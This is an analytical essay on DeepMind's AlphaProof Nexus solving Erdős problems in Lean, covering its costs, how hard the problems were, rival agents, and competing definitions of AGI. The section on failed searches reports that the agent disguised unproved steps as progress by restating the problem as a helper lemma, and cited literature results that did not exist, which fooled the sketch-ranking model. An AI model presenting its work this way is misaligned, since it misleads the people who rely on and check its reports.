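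In optimisation, the agent improved the known guarantee for a method that looks for a balance between two opposing goals, one to minimise a quantity and the other to maximise it. The new proof shows that the error after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t, a faster rate of convergence than the earlier analysis had established. The team had let the agent change the method's schedule of step sizes, so the agent searched for a schedule and a proof at the same time and found a new schedule that gives the stronger guarantee.

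The result in algebraic geometry settled a question that had been open for about fifteen years. It concerns pairs of different monomials (products of variables, such as x²y) in three variables with the same total degree. Each pair gives a sequence, which counts the monomials of each degree that divide at least one of them. For x²y and z³, the sequence is 1, 3, 3, 2. The agent proved that such a sequence is always log-concave, meaning that the square of each inner term is at least the product of its two neighbours. In this example, 3² is greater than both 1 × 3 and 3 × 2. The team gave the agent eight problems in this field, four of them open, and it solved two of the open ones.

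Some of the other successes needed more help from people. For a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent first solved a version with real numbers, but Green then explained that he had meant complex numbers. The agent couldn't immediately prove the complex version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, which the team stated formally, and the agent proved that it worked.

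### What "a few hundred dollars" leaves out

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of the Erdős solutions at a few hundred dollars each. This covers the Gemini calls in a successful search, but not AlphaProof, which they estimate at about $60 per problem, or the work of the people who wrote and checked the Lean statements.

The biggest omission is the cost of the 344 failed searches. The team calls finding the tractable problems "a significant computational investment" but doesn't give a total. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection of Lean statements, reports costs of up to $100 per problem in a separate test of a development version. At $100 each, the failed searches would have added about $34,000, or $3,800 per solved problem. The real figure may well be higher, because failed searches could run for 3,000 episodes.

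The OEIS conjectures were much cheaper. The team told Adamczewski that the solved ones cost roughly $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few.

### Which parts did the work?

After the main run, the team tested all four agents on the nine solved problems. Agents C and D each got ten attempts per problem, with ten subagents per attempt. Agents A and B each got 100 attempts, with one subagent per attempt. To make the results comparable, the team divided these 100 attempts into groups of up to ten and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it found a proof. The cost of a success included all spending on the group up to the point when the proof was found.

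Agent A solved all nine problems. The team plotted six of them in detail. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than agents A and B on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Agent B, which adds only AlphaProof to agent A, was more efficient than A on 12(ii) and 125, but AlphaProof made little difference on the other four.

Agent A solved all nine problems, but it was least reliable on problem 125, where only one of its ten groups of ten attempts found a proof. Agent D succeeded in half of its attempts on that problem. Agent D had already solved all nine problems before they were chosen for the test, so the test couldn't reveal any that agent A might solve and D might miss. It also doesn't show that agent A would have found nine solutions if the team had used it on all 353 statements from the start.

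The team then tested Agent A with two models smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro. With either Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts at each. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 hours of computation on Google's AI chips for each problem.

Removing AlphaProof and the shared population left the score at nine, and replacing the main model reduced it to zero. This is good evidence that the general model mattered most. Lean's contribution is harder to measure because the team didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. They credit the result to both better language models and the compiler's feedback. It surprised them because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a specialised theorem prover like AlphaProof, so its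 success is relevant to general capability, but it doesn't show how well such a model does where no compiler can check the work.

### Simpler agents since May

Later results mostly support the simple design. In August, Adamczewski gave several language models the same 492 OEIS conjectures, with little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at about the same average cost per success. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent improved the scores. But Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so much of the gain may have come from a better model rather than a simpler agent.

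In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. They developed their system, also called h1, at Meta and described it in October. It is a loop much like agent A, but it has better tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof, and it lets a single attempt continue for longer. They ran it 16 times on each of the six Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues had plotted. On five of them, h1 had a higher success rate per attempt than agent D and cost less than half as much per success.

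| System | Average success rate on the five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Agent D, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

These costs again leave out searches that found nothing. When Moalla and colleagues included their own failed searches, reaching the same success rate cost $138 per problem. They couldn't make the same correction for AlphaProof Nexus because its developers hadn't published the cost of its failed searches.

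The sixth problem was 125, and h1 failed on it all 16 times. When that problem is included, agent D has a slightly higher success rate per attempt, 72% to h1's 69%. All 16 failures ended with Lean timing out, so the cause may be h1's connection to Lean rather than the simple loop. Problem 125 is still the best evidence that agent D's extra machinery is sometimes worth having.

Moalla and colleagues see their results as an example of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But they also found that the details of a simple loop matter a great deal. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including one not to give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

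### How the searches failed

To find out what went wrong on the other problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of failed searches. They found two recurring faults.

The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the problem in slightly different words and had "sorry" for a proof. The rest of the sketch could then look like real progress, since everything followed from the lemma. This also happened in the successful episode on problem 125, where the fourth lemma repeated the original question. Gemini identified the repetition and broke the lemma into parts that AlphaProof could prove. It failed to do this in the unsuccessful searches, even though the prompt included an instruction not to hide several steps of reasoning behind a single "sorry".

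In other sketches, the agent left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, but the team found that these results didn't exist. The sketches were among the highest-rated in their searches, so the model that ranked them hadn't reliably detected the made-up results. A human reader without specialist knowledge could easily have accepted such a citation. But in Lean the lemma still had "sorry" where its proof should have been, so the system never counted the problem as solved.

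## How hard were the problems it solved?

The nine problems varied in difficulty, and most were probably neglected rather than famously hard. Neither their age nor the agent's failure rate is a good guide to how hard they were. Two had been open for 56 years, which makes them sound very hard, but the agent failed on 97.5% of the statements it tried, so the nine could be the easiest on the list. News reports mostly stressed the problems' age. The Decoder's headline was *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, and Zhang mentioned in October that two had been unsolved for more than 50 years.

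### What the nine results settled

The two 56-year-old questions are parts of problem 12. The variant of problem 138 dates from 1981. The other six questions date from 1992 to 1996, so a typical one had been open for about 30 years.

Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine results when they introduced their own benchmark. They count catalogue entries 26, 125, 152 and 846 as clearly settled. Bloom's site also marks 741 as solved, although one reading of its first part is open. Problems 12 and 138 remain open because each includes a question that the agent didn't answer.

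| Problem | What the agent settled | Earlier work that Tsoukalas and colleagues mention | Entry still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | two of three parts | partial results from 2001, 2004 and 2016 | yes |
| 26 | a weaker version of the original conjecture | a counterexample to the original | no |
| 125 | the question about lower density | none | no |
| 138 | a variant | none | yes |
| 152 | the whole question | none | no |
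| 741 | both parts | none | no, apart from one reading of part (i) |
| 846 | the whole question | a 2024 argument that also gives the answer | no |

The variant of problem 26 that the agent solved was harder than the original. Erdős had asked whether every sequence whose reciprocals add up to infinity can be shifted so that almost every whole number is a multiple of one of its members. Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. Tenenbaum then asked whether a shift can always bring the share of multiples as close to 100% as one likes, which is a weaker claim. The agent refuted it by building a sequence for which the share stays below 75% whatever the shift. This is a stronger result than Ruzsa's because refuting the weaker claim also refutes the original. Part of the agent's construction resembles Ruzsa's.

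In problem 138, the variant was much easier than the main question, which is whether the van der Waerden number W(k) eventually grows faster than every fixed exponential, such as 100ᵏ. The variant, which Erdős also posed, is only whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that the gap is always at least k. Adding up those gaps guarantees growth of only about k²/2, far slower than exponential.

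The proof is also short. It starts with a red and blue colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no evenly spaced run of k numbers in one colour, then extends it by k more numbers, one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete a red run of k + 1 numbers, in which case it is blue.

This can only fail if a red run and a blue run, each with k numbers, lead up to the same new number. Suppose the red run goes up in steps of 3 and the blue run in steps of 5. The number that is 15 places before the new one would belong to both runs, so it would have to be both red and blue. Other pairs of steps lead to the same contradiction, because each run must include a number added during the process, which keeps its steps shorter than k. Readers can follow this argument without advanced mathematics. Bloom soon pointed out that it also works when the two colours have runs of different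 lengths.

### Age and neglect

A problem can stay open for decades because experts keep failing to solve it, but many in Bloom's catalogue are open because hardly anyone has tried them. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the rush of AI attempts. In some cases a proof had existed for years and someone had only just found or verified it.

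Wouter van Doorn's work on problem 1102 shows that a problem's age can be a poor measure of its difficulty. Erdős posed the problem in 1981, but its page had no comments until van Doorn left one in October 2025. He had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics and worked for a customer-service company. By early November he had made progress without using AI. Tao thought the argument contained a mistake, but van Doorn convinced him that it was right.

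The number of people who have seriously tried a problem is a better guide to its difficulty than its age. By this measure, problem 12 is the hardest of the nine. Schoen published on it in 2001, Baier in 2004, and Elsholtz and Planitzer in 2016, but they got only partial results. Tsoukalas and colleagues list no earlier attempts at the questions the agent answered in problems 125, 138, 152 and 741. Mathematicians may still have tried them, since they rarely publish failed attempts.

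After the team posted its solutions to problem 12, someone noticed that a minor adjustment to the construction in Erdős and Sárközy's 1970 paper would have answered both parts. Erdős and Sárközy had missed the adjustment, and so had the four later authors. It is much easier to see that a small change is enough once somebody has shown that the answer is yes. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famously difficult open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked.

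Problem 846 has a similar history. After the agent solved it, people discussing it on Bloom's site established that the answer also follows from an argument published in 2024 by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. An internal OpenAI model found the result independently of Google DeepMind, so the best models of early 2026 could probably solve the problem without anything special in AlphaProof Nexus.

Older problems weren't consistently harder for the agents either. Problem 125 is the most recent of the nine, but it was the hardest for the simplest version of the system. Problem 741(ii) is two years older and cost less than $25 on average with every version the team tested on it.

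Bloom, who runs the catalogue, has criticised the use of the whole list as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May. None of the three is among the nine that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

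### Which problems the agent tried

The 2.5% success rate depends heavily on which problems volunteers had written in Lean. Some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same problem, so the share of separate problems solved could be higher or lower than 2.5%.

But volunteers had formalized many of the hard problems too. In August 2026 Bloom chose the 65 open problems he considered most difficult and interesting, and Formal Conjectures already had statements for 48 of them. The collection had grown since the agent's run in February, but many of these 48 were probably among the 344 it failed to solve. If so, the low success rate doesn't show that the nine problems it solved were trivial, because any mathematician who worked through the same list would also fail on most of it.

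Lean also affected which attempts succeeded. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents did best in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Lean's library is well developed and large tasks can often be split into manageable parts. In a less developed area, an agent may have the right idea and still fail because of gaps in the library. Some of the 344 failures could therefore be due to problems with formalisation rather than with the mathematics. For the same reason, the nine successes are poor evidence about mathematics as a whole. The team concedes that its agents can't yet solve most Erdős problems, and that they are even further from answering questions that need a lot of new theory.

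The catalogue contains more than 1,200 problems that vary widely in difficulty, so a moderately capable system will probably find a few it can solve. Quanta Magazine gives this range as one reason Erdős problems suit AI. The number of problems a system solves would be a better measure of its ability if someone had ranked them by difficulty beforehand.

### Success rates in 2026

Google DeepMind's run on 700 conjectures in January 2026 produced new solutions to 0.6% of them, or 1.9% including the forgotten solutions it found in the literature. This roughly matches the one to two percent in Ivanisvili and Seven's database.

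Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test later in the year. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Bloom selected only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof without human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

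| When | System | What it tried | New solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | various, in the public database | open Erdős problems | | 1–2% |
| January 2026 | Gemini | 700 conjectures | 4 | 0.6% |
| from February 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Lean statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| August 2026 or later | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| August 2026 or later | four other models | the same 68 | 0 | 0% |

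GPT-6 Astra's 3% is a much better result than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, because it comes from a list that Bloom had restricted to hard, interesting problems. The percentages alone therefore understate how much AI improved during the year. Only the newest of the five models could solve any problem on Bloom's list.

Problem 138 is on both lists, but the number covers two very different tasks. AlphaProof Nexus solved the variant with the short colouring argument. The benchmark has the main question about exponential growth, which GPT-6 Astra failed to solve.

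At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution to one of Bloom's hard problems costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which raised GPT-6 Astra's count to five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the five is problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how large the biggest number in a set must be if all the set's subsets have different sums. Erdős and Moser had worked on it, and later mathematicians had improved the known bounds, so in this case age was a sign of difficulty.

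In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that evidence about AI and open problems had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, he said, so the success rate is unknown. They often don't disclose costs or how much mathematicians guided the system, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

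The AlphaProof Nexus study reports its attempts more fully than most announcements do, because the team ran the agent on every statement in the collection and gave the total. Its cost figures leave out the failed searches. People didn't guide the proofs, but they corrected two ambiguous statements along the way. For problems 12 and 846, there was a short route from published work to a proof, and it is hard to tell whether the model learned the relevant ideas in training or found them itself.

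### The reception in *Science*

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 8 October 2026. According to Zhang, a commentary in the same issue declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived. Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked three researchers for their views. In *KI in der Mathematik*, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) see clear progress but don't think the systems so far could replace people.

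These judgements are compatible with a modest view of how hard the nine problems were. The study's central claim is that formal proof search can work on open problems at scale, and it also covers the OEIS conjectures and work in several other fields. Publication in a leading journal is evidence that this matters, but it doesn't show that the individual Erdős problems were hard. Lean had already checked the proofs, so their correctness didn't depend on the referees.

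Zhang also reports that some mathematicians worry heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over several decades, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". Tsoukalas and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that even failed attempts helped the mathematicians they worked with understand a problem, because the formal sketches showed exactly which steps were missing.

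### Why neglected problems still count

Even if most of the nine problems were neglected and needed only known techniques, solving them would require an ability that few people have. The solver must understand an unfamiliar question, decide whether the answer is yes or no, choose suitable methods and produce an argument without gaps. The agent did this for questions about divisibility, number bases, colourings and points in the plane. Alon has solved a few dozen, some of which may have been harder, but he is a leading specialist and it took him decades. Van Doorn, who has written several papers on Erdős problems, says that current AI systems are "clearly better at thinking and doing math than I am".

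Reliability makes this ability more useful. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Anyone who wants to know whether such a paper is right has to check it themselves. A Lean proof removes most of that work, so an expert can focus on judging whether the argument is interesting enough to study.

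Hobbyists have also solved open problems with ordinary chatbots. Price used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and the solution's strategy surprised specialists, according to Nature. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions himself. Access to a model that can solve such problems has become common, even if few people could solve them unaided, and this counts in favour of the models' ability.

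It is still unclear how that ability compares with a human expert's. Nobody has asked specialists to spend a few weeks on the same 353 statements, and they might well solve some that the agent missed. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their dollar figures aren't meant as a comparison with human mathematical labour. The low cost shows that the agent can work through a long list of problems that no specialist has time for, but not that it is better than a specialist who concentrates on one of them.

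## Does AGI have to match the best human minds?

Hassabis's definition sets an unusually high standard for AGI. Most rival definitions, including several from his own company, compare AI with ordinary adults, which makes AGI seem much closer. His remark about Erdős problems hardly depends on which definition is used, because solving them isn't enough for AGI under any of these definitions.

### The argument in steps

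At Davos, Hassabis gave his reasoning in a few sentences of conversation. It amounts to this:

1. A system is AGI only if it has every cognitive ability that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and physical skill as well.
2. Solving problems that other people have stated doesn't show that a system has all these abilities.
3. Therefore, no number of solved problems shows that a system is AGI.

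If AGI needs many abilities and solving problems can reveal only some of them, then solving more problems won't show that a system is AGI. Similarly, someone could get any number of perfect scores on a written driving test without being able to park a car.

The argument doesn't show that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, though, because a system could solve Erdős problems and have all the other abilities too. Hassabis would also need evidence that the other abilities are missing. He offered some, such as the state of robotics and the lack of continual learning, but it has nothing to do with Erdős problems.

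The argument depends mostly on its first step. If AGI has to include so much, the second step is hard to deny, because even if solving a hard problem takes real invention, a proof can't show that its author could also paint like Picasso or play tennis.

The first step requires both breadth, meaning every kind of ability, and height, meaning each ability at the level of the best people. The breadth requirement is enough to support the conclusion about Erdős problems, since a proof in number theory is almost no evidence of vision, long-term memory or social skill. The height requirement makes AGI much more distant and is harder to justify.

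### Einstein, Picasso and superintelligence

Hassabis rejected Kantrowitz's objection that a system with all these abilities would be superintelligent. He said individual humans had managed each feat, and he reserved the word "superintelligence" for things no human brain can do. His examples, in Kantrowitz's transcript, were thinking in 14 dimensions and plugging weather satellites into one's brain.

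His use of the word is fairly standard. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. A system that equalled Einstein at physics would fall well short of that.

But Kantrowitz had a point, because no single human has managed all the feats on Hassabis's list. Einstein produced a theory of gravity and Picasso founded a school of painting, but nobody has done both. Hassabis wants one system that could match such achievements "across all these domains" and also have the physical skill of elite athletes. Its range would be far wider than that of anyone who has ever lived, even if it didn't beat the best human at anything.

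Hassabis could defend his standard by pointing to what he calls the "human brain architecture". On this view, the standard is what a human brain can do, and one person's achievements are limited mostly by time. Einstein had only one career, so he had to choose between physics and painting in a way that a computer system doesn't. This is a reasonable goal for a machine, but it is an uneven comparison with humans because it sets a single AI system against the best members of a whole species. If AI designs were judged the same way, several separately trained systems could each contribute one of the feats.

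Elsewhere in the interview, Hassabis explained the "general" in AGI more simply. "When we say general, we mean general learning," he said, referring to a system's ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain. Ordinary people do this all the time, even though they don't make discoveries like relativity. The models of January 2026 stopped learning after training, so he could have denied on this ground alone that they were AGI.

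The history of the term only partly supports his claim that AGI has always had a scientific definition. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence almost anywhere it is needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, independently came up with the term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, AGI had to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones that it didn't know about when it was created. Both definitions require a wide range of abilities, but neither mentions matching the best human minds.

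### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg now divides AGI into two stages. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis's definition of AGI is roughly Legg's full AGI plus physical skill.

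Much of the apparent disagreement between the two founders comes from this difference in wording. Legg told the interviewer, Hannah Fry, that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, which is within the five to ten years that Hassabis gave Kantrowitz. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

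AlphaProof Nexus isn't minimal AGI. It writes Lean proofs and can't do most of an office worker's job, even though few office workers could solve an Erdős problem. General models are much better candidates. Judging by his forecast, Legg thought in November 2026 that they still fell short but might not for long.

### Levels and percentiles

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, presented in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems separately on generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance ranges from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (superhuman, better than every human). The levels between are emerging, competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (90th percentile) and virtuoso (99th percentile). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the framework's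 table, in which the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are virtuoso narrow systems and no general system had reached that level.

AlphaProof Nexus also belongs on the narrow side of the table. Its level is unclear without a direct comparison with skilled mathematicians. Solving more Erdős problems could raise that level but could not make the system general. On the general side, Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level. For the models of late 2026, it seems better to ask how far up they have moved than whether they are AGI.

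In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, proposed a way to measure this. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (which includes speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take tests of each faculty. A system that beat the median person in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One that reached the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

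Even the 99th percentile is far below Hassabis's standard, since one adult in a hundred reaches it and people like Ramanujan are much rarer. Burnell and colleagues considered comparing AI with the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same problem makes the best human mind an awkward standard to test against.

The researchers at Hassabis's company also left creativity off the list of faculties, although it is the ability he cares about most. They doubted that anyone could measure it objectively, because people disagree about how to define it and judging the quality of something entirely new is highly subjective. They would test related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking.

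Nobody could fill in such a profile at the time, because there were no good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Proofs of Erdős problems would count mainly towards reasoning and problem solving.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Marcus, who later circulated Hassabis's remark. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a system with all 100 points is AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results.

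| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in October 2025, three months before Price and Barreto's solution to problem 728. The mathematics tests stop at calculus because a well-educated adult doesn't need to know more. The Erdős problems AI has solved since then therefore add nothing to the mathematics score, though the ability behind them might add a few points at most for reasoning. Hassabis said it didn't matter how many such problems a system solved, and his claim is almost literally true under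 this much easier definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people can do as the standard for AGI. They also leave out physical skills, because they want to measure only mental abilities. They disagree with Hassabis on both points but agree with him about memory, which they call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information over the long term.

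They warn that developers can hide such a gap with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take weeks. AlphaProof Nexus uses a similar workaround when it leaves comments in a file for its next episode. These comments are enough for a proof search, where everything relevant fits in one file.

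The total depends on debatable choices about how to weight and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also point out that a system that scored 90 but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. Adding the scores hides this kind of weakness, but multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the total of 57. They describe a 2025 model, though, so they don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

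### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This is close to Hassabis's remark about general learning. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

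In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and its main rivals scored below 1% on a test made up of games that members of the public can figure out, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). Within a few months of that test, the same model wrote AlphaProof Nexus's proofs, which solved problems that had been open for decades. This is strong evidence that solving Erdős problems doesn't require the kind of general ability that ordinary people have.

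The gap on this test soon closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. With OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer moves with that system than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans.

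The difference between the two scores shows how much memory matters, and it raises the question of which score should count as the model's. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and the foundation said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Still, no system could approach this result when Hassabis said "nowhere near", and anyone repeating the phrase in late 2026 has to account for it.

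### OpenAI's definition and Brockman's claim

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work". Solving Erdős problems counts for very little under this definition, since a solution seldom earns more than a small cash prize. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, when it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

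The company has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" A system could be smarter than most people at most things and still fail Hassabis's test.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a few years might decide that AGI had arrived with this model. He left readers to judge for themselves but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, citing the Washington Post).

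Brockman was vaguer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and then called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

Brockman singled out Astra's ability to use a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. This ability is relevant to minimal AGI and to OpenAI's charter, and Hassabis's list doesn't rule it out as evidence of progress. But it doesn't show whether Astra can come up with new theories or new kinds of art. Brockman and Hassabis could therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

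Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, raised a more practical objection, saying he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a fair challenge even for someone who rejects Hassabis's standard, because minimal AGI might be allowed a few strange failures but not a large number.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. In a podcast that week, he repeated the claim but put the chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia on their own at zero, according to Cheng. A system with every human ability would presumably have some chance of doing so, so he evidently had a lower standard in mind.

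Whether the general models of late 2026 count as AGI depends heavily on which of these definitions is used. AlphaProof Nexus meets none of them because it does only one kind of work.

| Definition | Standard | General models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | every human ability at its highest, including physical skill | well short |
| Legg's minimal AGI | cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | close, going by his forecast |
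| Levels of AGI | performance and generality, judged separately | general, but at a disputed level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult in ten abilities | unclear, since GPT-5's 57% is from 2025 |
| ARC Prize | learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | matched people on one test, but not declared AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | beating humans at most economically valuable work | "the AGI era", according to Brockman |

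### The case that AGI is already here

Seven months before Brockman's announcement, four academics argued in Nature that AI already had general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

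They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier, expert, includes gold-medal olympiad results and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say the best language models have reached the expert tier, which is more than we ask of other people.

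Chen and colleagues therefore consider Hassabis's standard for human-level AI superhuman. Their argument is the most direct challenge to his requirement that AGI match the best human minds. Nobody doubts a neighbour's general intelligence just because she has never come up with a theory of physics, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a stricter rule. Chen and colleagues also reject the requirement of physical skill, citing Stephen Hawking, who did physics while almost completely paralysed.

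They are less convincing about breadth. When the comment appeared in February 2026, language models still had very little lasting memory and were about to score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Such gaps are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks. The philosophy news site Daily Nous discussed the comment in a post, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and David Duffy replied by comparing the models' gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. People with these conditions can still be generally intelligent, but they may be unable to do many ordinary jobs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the models have general intelligence more than the claim that they can do almost everything.

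*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written within days of the comment, criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from the idea of general intelligence to that of AGI. Daniel Story noticed a related problem in the discussion on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with humans, then dismiss the demand that it have a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, their own definition should count it.

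Will Conner, another commenter, thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they said would count as intelligent even if it only answered when asked. Conner thought this argument was too hasty. He added that Hawking was a poor example of intelligence without a body, since Hawking had a body and made his own decisions. AlphaProof Nexus falls short of Conner's standard because people choose its problems, although it sets smaller goals within a proof.

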